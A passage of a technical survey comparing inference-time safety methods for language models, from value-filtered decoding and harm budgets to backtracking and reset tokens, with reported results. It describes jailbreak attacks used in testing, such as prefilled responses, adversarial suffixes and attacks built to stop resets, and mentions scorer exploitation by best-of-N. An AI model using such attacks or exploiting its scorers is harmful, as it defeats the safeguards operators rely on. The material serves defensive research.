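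If all K candidates fail, the system uses the one with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below the limit. This fallback is rare when most of the probability lies on permitted tokens. In the running example, the chance that two draws both fail is 4 percent. If 95 percent of the probability lay on forbidden tokens, even 40 draws would all fail 13 percent of the time. In the experiments, which used K = 40, the fallback rate stayed below 10 percent except at the highest limit on one dataset, where it was about 70 percent. Varying K between 10 and 80 had no clear effect on harmlessness or helpfulness.

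A filter without a fallback has to keep searching. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, built one that collects 30 permitted tokens before it draws from them. It uses a text-so-far score h, which is positive for acceptable text, and permits a token only if

h(prefix + token) ≥ γ · h(prefix).

At γ = 0, the filter only keeps the score from falling below zero. Higher values also limit how fast the score may fall, and at γ = 1 it may never fall. The test used Llama 3 8B, and the goal was positive sentiment rather than low toxicity. With γ between 0 and 0.8, the filter rejected between 300 and 575 tokens per 30-token continuation. With γ = 1, it rejected about 10,500, and the text ended in a string of hashtags.

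Miyaoka and Inoue note that a filter of this kind can also reject text too early. Their example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", whose first half looks bad without the second. They reduce the problem by judging several tokens together. A safety value avoids it in principle because it forecasts how the text will turn out.

### How much the filter changes

Einbinder and colleagues tested value-filtered decoding on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using prompts from BeaverTails, the related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The scorer was a small neural network that takes the base model's internal activity as input. To train it, the researchers generated 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B label each response as safe or unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B also judged the final results, which may have favoured methods that use this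 scorer.

The filter was compared with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, using the same scorer for all four methods. CARDS also redraws tokens, but it accepts each one with a probability that depends exponentially on its value. Each point on the curves is an average over 500 prompts. For a given level of harmlessness, the filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's. The difference came mainly from safe responses, where the other methods lost both similarity and helpfulness. On unsafe responses, the four methods performed about equally.

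The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. The filter matched or slightly exceeded the other methods on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, and had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its main benefit is that it stays close to the base model.

The next table gives the filter's results on HH-RLHF, where 84 percent of the base model's responses were harmless. The researchers set the limit by choosing what share of false alarms to allow. A false alarm is an intervention on a response that would have ended harmless, so allowing more of them means a higher limit.

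| False alarms allowed | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

The mildest setting brought no improvement. At the 45 percent setting, the share of harmful responses fell from 16 to 6.5 percent, but the filter changed 56 percent of all responses. Since only 16 percent were originally harmful, the filter changed harmless responses in at least 40 percent of all cases. It therefore altered the base model's output often, although the three competing methods changed every response. Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted refusing a harmful request as unhelpful.

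The published examples show how small an intervention can be. In one, a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town. The base model said that tampering with hydrants is illegal without "permission", then gave step-by-step instructions. When the filter rejected "permission" and drew "authorization" instead, the response went on to advise against the idea. The two words mean the same thing, so the improvement came more from a new random continuation than from removing a harmful word.

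The filter can also make a response less safe. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model refused and suggested safe alternatives. With the filter, which intervened partway through the refusal, the response went on to describe what the device contains. The proof shows that filtering does not reduce average safety if the scorer's values are exact. In practice those values are estimates, and a single response can get worse even when they are exact.

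A larger test produced a smaller improvement. HenDav's *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, the documentation for a released scorer of this type, reports results on 2,178 HH-RLHF prompts that were not used to train the scorer. Unsafe responses fell from 46 to 36 percent, and an independent helpfulness score fell from 0.532 to 0.466. The filter considered only 8 candidates per token and rejected those with an estimated probability of harm above 0.3 (a safety value below 0.7).

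HenDav also reports that the base model's internal activity differs slightly depending on whether it generates a text token by token or reads the finished text in one pass. A scorer trained on activity from the one-pass reading can therefore classify responses well but still fail to steer generation.

### Errors near the limit

The filter uses the estimated value only to decide whether a token is above or below the limit, so an error has no effect unless it moves a token across the limit. But in the exponential formula, every error changes the probabilities, and a larger λ amplifies the change.

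Einbinder and colleagues calculated the worst case for both rules when no estimate is off by more than η. They measured the damage as the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that the errors move from some tokens to others. For the exponential formula, it is at most

tanh(λη/2).

For the filter, let M₊ be the base model's probability for tokens with values between c and c + η, which an error could wrongly remove. Let M₋ be its probability for tokens with values between c − η and c, which an error could wrongly admit. The worst case is the larger of

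M₊/Z and M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋).

In the running example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and estimates can be off by 0.1. No token has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, so the errors cannot change which tokens the filter forbids. With the exponential formula, the same errors could move up to 10 percent of the probability at λ = 2 and up to 46 percent at λ = 10.

With a limit of 0.75, the exponential formula has the advantage instead. The filter should now permit only "friendly", but if the estimate for "loud" is 0.76 instead of 0.70, "loud" passes and gets 37.5 percent of the probability. The same error would still move at most 10 percent under the exponential formula at λ = 2. The filter therefore resists errors well only when tokens divide clearly into safe and unsafe ones, with few near the limit.

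The researchers confirmed this in simulations with 50 artificial tokens and a limit of 0.55, shifting every estimate by 0.05 in the most damaging direction. When most of the probability lay on tokens with values around 0.2 or 0.8, only 3 percent of the filter's choices were truly below the limit. The share was 58 percent when most of the probability lay on tokens with values around 0.4, and it rose to 86 percent when the errors doubled to 0.10.

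Even in the borderline cases, the average value of the filter's choices was about 0.04 higher than that of the exponential formula's. But this comparison favours the filter, because it required an estimated value of at least 0.55 from each token, while the exponential formula only had to bring the average up to 0.55.

The researchers also added random noise to the scores of real models and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding. The noise level is relative to the normal variation of the scores within a response. These are the shares of harmless responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the base model reached 0.76:

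| Noise level | Value-filtered decoding | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| 0.25 | 0.920 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.795 |

Across the three datasets, the filter was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons. This shows that it remains useful with noisy scores, but not that noise harms it less than it harms Controlled Decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points between no noise and the highest noise level, while Controlled Decoding lost none. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the main experiments, where even the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two tokens by only 22 percent, so the accuracy of the scores had little effect on its results. The standard errors imply only about 200 prompts per result, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

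One remedy for estimation error is a safety margin. If no estimate is off by more than η, a filter that requires an estimated value of at least c + η permits only tokens whose true value is at least c. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for a score of the text so far. They argue that a plain limit lets a text stay arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error could push it across. They prove that their controller maintains the margin, but only in a simplified mathematical model in which text changes continuously instead of token by token, and they state that the guarantee does not extend to deployed language models.

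A margin large enough to cover realistic errors can also remove ordinary words. In the tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the scorer's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, and errors on single tokens can be larger. A margin of 0.2 would raise a limit of 0.5 to 0.7, which is the value of "loud", so any underestimate of that value would remove the word.

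## The case for capping the harm of the whole response

Users read the finished response, so that is where a limit on harm should apply. Value-filtered decoding stays as close as it can to the base model, whether or not the base model is helpful. A cap on the whole response lets the system look for the most helpful response that is safe enough:

maximise R(response), subject to C(response) ≤ d,

where R is a reward model's score for helpfulness, C is a cost model's score for harm, and d is the most harm the operator will accept.

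A cap on the whole response also catches small harms that add up. If a response contains twenty mildly insulting sentences, each with a harm score of 1, a limit of 2 per sentence would allow all of them, but a limit of 10 for the whole response would be reached after ten. A history lesson may need one ugly quotation with a score of 4, which the per-sentence limit would block and the whole-response limit would allow. The operator also doesn't have to guess how strongly to steer the model, because the required strength follows from the limit.

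### Spending a budget

InferenceGuard, which first appeared in 2025, applies such a cap during generation. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) present it in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. The method splits the harm of a response into costs for its parts and keeps a running balance:

budget left after a step = budget left before it − cost of the step.

The full formula also gives later harm very slightly less weight. The balance can only fall, so a polite ending cannot make up for an abusive beginning. The system uses both the prefix and the balance to choose each continuation. This idea comes from Sauté RL, a 2022 method for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sauté RL was designed to keep every run within its budget, not just the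 average run.

Suppose a user asks how a famous bank fraud worked, and the budget is 10. The costs and forecasts below are invented.

| Step | Candidate passage | Cost | Budget left | Forecast chance of staying within budget | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who the fraudster was | 2 | 8 | 0.95 | Keep |
| 2 | How he forged the letters | 4 | 4 | 0.30 | Reject |
| 2 | Which warnings the bank missed | 3 | 5 | 0.90 | Keep |
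| 3 | A victim's abusive outburst, in full | 6 | −1 | 0 | Reject |
| 3 | The trial and the sentence | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | Keep |

The passage about forging letters is within the harm limit, but it will probably lead to instructions that exceed it. The outburst would have been within the limit at step 1, when none of the allowed harm had been used.

The forecasts come from a critic, a model with about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the base model's internal activity. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. In the main experiments, the base model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each. The system gives a large penalty to any continuation that the critic predicts will exceed the budget, ranks the others by predicted helpfulness, keeps the best 32 and repeats the process. If no continuation passes, the system tries once more, avoiding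 the tokens that the failed continuations had in the same positions.

A balance is of little use without a forecast. The researchers also tried adding a balance to ARGS and another token-by-token method, but it did not help. The balance did not affect which tokens the methods chose until the budget ran out, and by then the response could not recover.

### What "almost surely safe" assumes

"Almost surely" means with probability 1, and the claim has a short proof. Every response that exceeds the budget gets an infinite penalty, and unhelpfulness is penalized too. The best way of generating text is the one with the lowest average penalty. If it had any chance of producing a response over budget, its average penalty would be infinite. So if its average penalty is finite, the probability of such a response is zero.

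The proof assumes that the cost model's scores are correct, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. It also assumes that staying within the budget is possible and that the system finds the optimal solution. InferenceGuard only approximates that solution, using a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. If the second attempt also fails, InferenceGuard continues with text that is over budget.

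The researchers tested InferenceGuard on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with a budget of 10. Beaver-v3-7B has had safety training, but Alpaca-7B has not. The table includes two simpler search methods. Best-of-N selection writes N complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beam search, used here without a critic, builds responses in blocks and keeps the best partial ones. "Fixed price" means that the score subtracts a constant multiple of the cost, and "budget" means that the score penalises only responses whose cost exceeds the budget.

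| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| ARGS, fixed price | 75.8% | 3.21 | 111 | 81.0% | 2.26 | 127 |
| Best-of-200, fixed price | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
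| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard kept the most responses within the harm budget on both models. On Alpaca, 9 percent of its responses still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's guarantee did not fully hold in practice. On Beaver, beam search with the same budget was just as helpful and nearly as safe, so the critic added little to a model that was already fairly safe.

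The same cost and reward models guided the search and judged the results, so these numbers measure how well each method scored on those models. The search also made an Alpaca response take about 65 times as long. Because the system keeps 32 alternatives open, it cannot show the user the start of a response while generating the rest. The researchers leave deliberate attacks on the safeguards to future work.

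Adding up harm scores across a response favors short answers, because a response that stops early adds up to little harm. Most of ARGS's answers were very short for this reason. Dividing the total by the length would instead favor long answers, because harmless padding would lower the average.

### A price for each requirement

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* takes its approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often pursue one main goal and settle for "good enough" on the others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this to decoding in a method called SITAlign. The operator names one score to maximise, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum for each of the others, such as harmlessness. At every step, SITAlign looks for the next-token probabilities p that

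maximise Σ p(z)Q₁(z) − β KL(p‖π), subject to Σ p(z)Qᵢ(z) ≥ bᵢ for every other score i.

Here Qᵢ(z) is a forecast of the finished response's score i if the next token is z, bᵢ is the minimum for that score, and β sets how closely p must follow the base model's probabilities π. The solution is again an exponential formula:

p(z) ∝ π(z) × exp([Q₁(z) + Σ λᵢQᵢ(z)] / β).

The dual variable λᵢ is the amount of the main score the system will give up for one more point of score i. It is zero if the minimum for score i is already met.

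For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely before scoring and β is 1. Token A has a forecast helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of 0.4, while token B has a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 0.9. If harmlessness is given zero weight, A gets a probability of 0.73, and the average harmlessness is 0.53. If the operator requires an average of 0.7, the weight on harmlessness rises to about 2.8, and A's probability falls to 0.40. A can still be chosen, even though its harmlessness is below 0.7, because the requirement applies to the average over the possible next tokens.

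Computing the exact weight for each requirement at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation that it can solve in one step. To forecast how the whole response will score, it considers 10 candidate tokens and has an already trained model complete the response after each one. The paper proves an upper limit on how much performance is lost by using approximate weights. This limit grows with the size of the weights, so the guarantee is weakest where a requirement is hard to meet.

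The experiments used GPT-4 as the judge and measured the win-tie rate, which is how often a response did at least as well as the baseline model's. The researchers ran a separate experiment to find which reward scores GPT-4 rated as harmless, then set the minimum for harmlessness so that SITAlign reached a 50 percent win-tie rate on that score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher than that of multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of the scores. With humour in place of harmlessness, the advantage was about 10 percent.

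However, multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign balanced the two goals differently rather than improving on both. An operator who thinks meeting the minimum for harmlessness is enough will prefer SITAlign's balance. When a user asked which tools would dismember a body, both methods refused, but SITAlign also suggested a funeral director for anyone who needed to deal with human remains legally.

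### One price for all prompts

SITAlign computes new prices at every token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose a single price for all prompts in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026. Their method scores a complete response by

R(response) − λ × C(response).

Suppose one response has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm score of 3, and another has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm score of −1. If harm is given no weight, the first response ranks higher, by 5 to 3. If 0.6 is subtracted from helpfulness for each point of harm, the second ranks higher, by 3.6 to 3.2.

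To find the right price, the researchers start from the goal of Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below a limit τ. For a given price, the best distribution over complete responses is

p(response) ∝ π(response) × exp([R − λC] / β).

As λ rises, the average cost under this distribution changes at a rate of −Var(C)/β, where Var(C) is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost. A computer can therefore find the required λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

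The calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The researchers resampled these data 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and chose a price near the top of the resulting range in case real prompts turned out to be harder. They then used the price to choose among 20 responses from Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | Price | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
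| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The average harm score stayed within every achievable limit. The penalty on harm rises steeply near the strictest of these limits because the base model rarely writes anything less harmful, and no penalty can select a response that the model did not write.

The choice of limit is less principled than the choice of penalty for harm. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because Llama's average harm score was already low. These limits reflect what each model could achieve, not a fixed level of acceptable harm.

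### Every response or the average

InferenceGuard caps the harm of each response, whereas Lagrangian Reward Augmentation caps the average harm over all prompts and responses. The argument at the start of this section supports only the cap on each response, because harmless answers to other users don't help a user who receives a harmful one.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for the problem that very safe responses can offset unsafe ones in an average. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a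 cap on the average did not make it safer. Training that penalised only costs above zero, so that very safe responses could not offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

InferenceGuard's results show the same effect during generation. On Beaver, it barely changed the average harm score, from −2.89 to −2.94, but reduced the share of responses over the limit from 24 percent to zero. On Alpaca, choosing among 500 responses with a large fixed penalty on harm produced a lower average harm score than InferenceGuard without its critic (−1.44 against −0.63), but 46 percent of the chosen responses were over the limit, compared with 12 percent for InferenceGuard.

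If a response's score is its helpfulness minus its harm multiplied by a fixed weight, enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. With a weight of 0.6, a response with a helpfulness of 10 and a harm of 5 scores 7, and beats a harmless response with a helpfulness of 2. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead applies a large fixed penalty to harm above the limit. When this method was used to choose among 10 responses, over 90 percent of the answers were safe, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF.

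A model trained under a cap on average harm can also exceed that cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a training method that meets it with a stated probability.

Several of the researchers behind Lagrangian Reward Augmentation had criticised caps on average harm a few months earlier. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that an average can hide rare but severe harm. A hundred responses with a harm score of 1 each have the same average as 99 with a score of 0 and one with a score of 100. They compare the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, and aim to make scores above any given level less likely than they are with the reference model. An operator can give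 extra weight to the worst cases, for example in a medical service. This is stricter than a cap on the average, but it still does not limit the harm of each response.

Under a cap on each response, a single terrible sentence could still use up the whole budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem in control systems by turning the remaining budget into a limit for the next step. If a response had 8 points of its budget and four passages left, such a rule might allow 2 points for the next passage. This combines the budget with the kind of local limit described in the previous section.

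### Waiting for the finished response

Chittepu and colleagues also used their penalty for harm in three methods that adjust every token: ARGS, Controlled Decoding (CD-Q version) and PARGS, a variant of ARGS whose reward model is trained on partial responses. They compared these with best-of-20 selection on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, using separate models to score helpfulness and harm. By those scores, best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that leaves the base model unchanged. With Llama, the token-level methods were more harmless but less helpful than the unsteered model. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better than all of these methods.

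This result counts against intervening early. A finished response is easier to score than a prefix, and best-of-20 leaves the base model's wording unchanged. The penalty weight on harm is also exact only for complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that in a token-level method it is a reasonable guess, which does not guarantee that average harm stays below the limit. Controlled Decoding did best of the three token-level methods, and it is the only one whose scorer is trained to predict the final score.

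The comparison has weaknesses. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, best-of-20 scored about the same at every harm penalty, including zero, while Controlled Decoding's responses became steadily more harmless as the penalty rose. The researchers attribute this to the judge, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models). The token-level methods also used only one steering strength, a setting separate from the harm penalty, and a weaker one might have preserved more helpfulness.

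Besides causing a wait, best-of-N can select a response that exploits a flaw in the scorer, and a larger N makes this more likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant that provably avoids this under its assumptions. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) concerns the equivalent problem with safety limits.

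Selection cannot help if every candidate is harmful. When the selection rule chose among 500 complete responses from Alpaca for each prompt, only 66 percent of the chosen responses were within the harm budget. The rule always picks a response within budget if there is one, so all 500 candidates must have been over budget for about a third of the prompts. This would practically never happen if every prompt had the same 29 percent chance of a response within budget, so the failures must be concentrated on prompts that Alpaca almost always answers harmfully. InferenceGuard, which intervenes every 32 tokens, kept 91 percent of responses within budget in half the time. The case against early intervention is therefore strongest for methods that adjust every token, and for base models that already write some acceptable responses to most prompts.

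## The case for going back and rewriting

A token filter has to reject a word before the base model writes it, but toxicity often lies in a phrase rather than in any one word. "People from that town are the reason I lock my car" contains no toxic word, and the insult exists only once the sentence is complete. A filter would have to predict the insult at "the" or "reason", where most continuations are innocent. A system that can delete text can wait for the whole sentence, score it, and rewrite it if the score is bad.

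Deleting text also helps a system recover when what it has already written leaves few good ways to continue. In the earlier example of the taxi driver, a filter that started after "I'm going to kill" could only steer the sentence to "something". A system that can delete those four words has better options.

Rewriting one passage also requires generating far less text than redrawing the whole response. Suppose a response has ten sentences, and each has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Only 2.8 percent of responses would be harmless, so a system that redraws the whole response each time would generate about 354 sentences on average to get a harmless response. A system that redraws only the harmful sentences would generate about 14 sentences on average.

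### An early comparison

The earliest evidence comes from *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi et al., 2022). Its method, UDDIA, makes small temporary changes to the base model's parameters at every token, guided by PPLM's toxicity classifier. It starts by changing the upper 18 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers. If the finished text's perplexity is above a limit, UDDIA discards the text and generates it again, changing three fewer layers each time, until the text is fluent enough. The researchers call this "redo". Using 1,000 prompts with five continuations each, they compared it with a version that corrected individual tokens only where the classifier's toxicity score crossed a threshold.

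| Version | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at every token, with redo | 4.3% | 22.4 |
| Steering at every token, without redo | 4.0% | 47.1 |
| Correcting single tokens | 14.3% | 37.6 |

Yang and colleagues infer that toxic content may span many tokens, and add that the classifier may be too inaccurate for a threshold. But poor fluency, not toxicity, triggers a redo, and toxicity was just as low without redoing the text. The advantage over correcting single tokens therefore came from steering at every token. Redoing the text restored the fluency lost to this steering and at most doubled the generation time. The experiment shows that a system can steer strongly if it can start again when fluency drops, but not that rewriting removes toxicity better than correcting single tokens does.

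### Redrawing one segment at a time

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CARDS, a method that uses a score of the content to decide when to rewrite. The base model writes a short segment, and a reward model scores the text so far. The system then either keeps the segment or deletes it and draws another.

Where a segment ends matters because an ordinary reward model can misjudge text that stops mid-phrase. CARDS ends a segment when the base model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, reaches a set level, or when the segment reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. For example, the next token is nearly certain after "The capital of France is", but once "Paris" is added, the sentence could continue in many ways. With segments cut this way, the reward model came closest to its accuracy on complete responses,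 and its scores predicted the final reward better.

The system keeps a segment if

u < e^((r − τ)/β),

where r is the reward, τ is the threshold, β sets the tolerance for low rewards, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. A segment that reaches the threshold always stays. If β is 0.5, a segment that falls short by 1 point stays 14 percent of the time. For segments below the threshold, this has the same effect as the exponential formula for reweighting tokens, because the base model's probability of drawing a segment gets multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). As β approaches zero, the rule turns into a strict limit. The threshold rises as the response grows, since longer texts tend to earn higher rewards.

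With Llama 7B, CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses, compared with 235 minutes for best-of-20 selection and 239 for token-by-token methods such as ARGS. It still generated about 6.5 tokens for every token in the final response.

The safety gains were small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 100 to 93 percent with Llama 7B and from 71 to 63 percent with Mistral 7B. This is probably because the base model rarely writes anything safe to choose from, which also limits best-of-N selection.

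Errors in the scorer make this problem worse. Suppose a scorer passes 95 percent of harmless segments and mistakenly passes 10 percent of harmful ones. If 20 percent of the segments drawn are harmful, only about 3 percent of those that pass are harmful. But if 98 percent are harmful, the system needs eight or nine attempts on average to get a segment past the scorer, and 84 percent of the segments that pass are harmful.

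### Checking each claim with a guard model

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li replace the reward model with a guard model, a classifier that assigns scores to categories such as "safe", "violence" and "group hate". The guard checks the text after every claim, which here means roughly a sentence. A claim ends where a full stop or a line break becomes likely, provided that the claim has reached a minimum length. The system then goes back to the end of the previous claim if

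score for "safe" − highest score for a harmful category ≤ α.

If the guard gives 0.6 to "safe" and 0.3 to "violence", the difference is 0.3. The system keeps the claim if α is 0.2 but deletes and rewrites it if α is 0.5, so a higher α means more rewriting. If the system makes no progress after many attempts, it adds random noise to the base model's stored internal results to get a different continuation.

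Kang and colleagues state that, without these disturbances, their method produces safe responses in the same proportions as the base model does. This is not true in general, even under their assumption that one harmful claim makes the whole response harmful. Suppose the base model opens equally often with claim A or claim B, both harmless. The second and last claim is safe 90 percent of the time after A, but only 10 percent after B. Of the base model's safe responses, 90 percent therefore begin with A. C-SafeGen keeps whichever opening it draws and rewrites only the second claim, so only half of its responses begin with A.

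All of these responses still pass the guard, but a response that begins with B needs an average of ten attempts at its second claim. If B had no safe continuation, the system would be stuck, because it never goes back more than one claim. A forecast such as the safety value would have given a warning at B.

C-SafeGen also certifies an upper limit on risk, and this certificate doesn't depend on the faulty result. The operator runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and records a risk score for each response, equal to 1 minus the guard's score for "safe". A statistical formula then adds a margin to the average risk score to get the limit. If the average is 0.05 over 500 prompts, the limit is just under 0.08 with 95 percent confidence. The operator can also start from a target and test several settings against it. The more settings there are, the stricter the test for each one. With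 a target of 0.10, the risk stayed below the target at every setting the researchers tested, and it was lower at higher values of α.

The certificate limits only the average risk over many prompts, not the risk of each response. It relies on the guard's scores, so it does not count harm that the guard misses. It also applies only to prompts that resemble the calibration prompts, and new kinds of attack may not resemble them.

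The researchers tested C-SafeGen on harmful requests with added strings of characters designed to bypass the model's safety training. It had the lowest risk of the six methods they compared. A response took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the guard reused its earlier computation, compared with over 40 for best-of-10 selection. The researchers measured risk with the same guard that triggered the rewriting, which favours C-SafeGen, and they did not measure helpfulness in these tests.

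### Training the model to start again

CARDS and C-SafeGen redraw from the same prefix, so apart from C-SafeGen's random disturbances, each attempt is as likely to fail as the last. A model can do better if it generates the new attempt with the rejected text still in its context. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token after a harmful passage. The service shows the user only what comes after the token, but the earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new response. The base model itself computes the probability of the reset token, which acts as a running score. Unlike CARDS and C-SafeGen, this method requires retraining the base model.

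The first stage of training teaches the model to follow the opening of a harmful response with the reset token and a safe response, but doesn't train it to write the harmful opening. The second stage uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe response over a fully harmful response. It also trains the model to prefer a safe response over one that starts safely, resets and then turns harmful. The first stage alone made little difference because the models still rarely used the token.

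The table shows the share of harmful responses with and without reset training for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Gemma | Gemma with reset | Llama | Llama with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, always choosing the likeliest token | 10.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| At least one harmful response in 10 random draws | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
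| Attack designed to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN, an attack that uses long, fluent prompts | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

Resetting helped in every test, including against an attacker who knew about the token. Responses after a reset were almost always safe, so one reset was usually enough. Most failures were harmful responses that did not trigger a reset. In one published example, the Llama model wrote a threatening message to an actor without resetting.

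False resets were common. On harmful requests, Gemma reset in 61 percent of its responses and Llama in 50 percent, although the models without reset training gave harmful responses to fewer than 11 percent of these requests. In one case, Llama refused to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and refused again.

These false resets slow the model only slightly. The first useful word arrived about a second later on average, and the output per second fell by about 12 percent. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit, which divides the odds of a reset at each step by about 150, removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of harmful responses. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset, and helpfulness scores changed little. A user still gets a response after a false reset, so an operator can tolerate more false alarms than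 with a system that ends the response.

### Going back only as far as necessary

A reset discards the whole response, including the good parts. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and then one offensive comment. Their own model can return to any point in the response. It writes a token that marks the start of a correction, repeats the harmful passage, writes a second token and a replacement, and then continues. Each safety policy can have its own token, and an operator can make that token more or less likely. For example, a medical researcher could switch off the rule against medical advice.

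The researchers tested BSAFE by having Gemma 2 9B continue 100 responses that began normally and then turned harmful. The continuation was harmful in 52 percent of cases with the ordinary model, 45 percent with a model trained to reset, and 9 percent with BSAFE. Scores on mathematics problems hardly changed. The test favours BSAFE, since its training data consisted of similar responses.

Several of the same researchers later found that BSAFE's training data had made the model's ordinary answers worse. A judge preferred a standard model's answers 72 percent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) therefore built new data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the base model, so that the correct place to return to and a good way to continue were known in advance. With this data, the judge preferred the model's answers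 about as often as the standard model's.

They also replaced the repeated passage with a short command. The model names the type of violation and writes a token that means "backtrack by X tokens". The service deletes that many tokens from the text the user sees, while the model continues with the deleted passage still in its context. This saves about 73 tokens, or roughly 3 seconds, per correction compared with BSAFE.

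After training on these examples, the model practises on its own responses. Another language model, the critic, judges each response and assigns a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without backtracking | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in place without backtracking | −1 |
| Backtracks although the passage was harmless | −0.5 |
| Backtracks from a violation and continues well | +1 |
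| Backtracks from a violation, but the new text is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

Under these rewards, backtracking is better than carrying on when the probability p that the latest passage is harmful is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. This assumes that the rest of the response is safe and that corrections always succeed, so that backtracking earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average and carrying on earns (1 − p) − p. A larger penalty for needless backtracking would raise the threshold. The scheme also rewards a corrected violation as much as a response that was safe throughout, which gives the model little incentive to avoid harmful passages that it can reliably correct.

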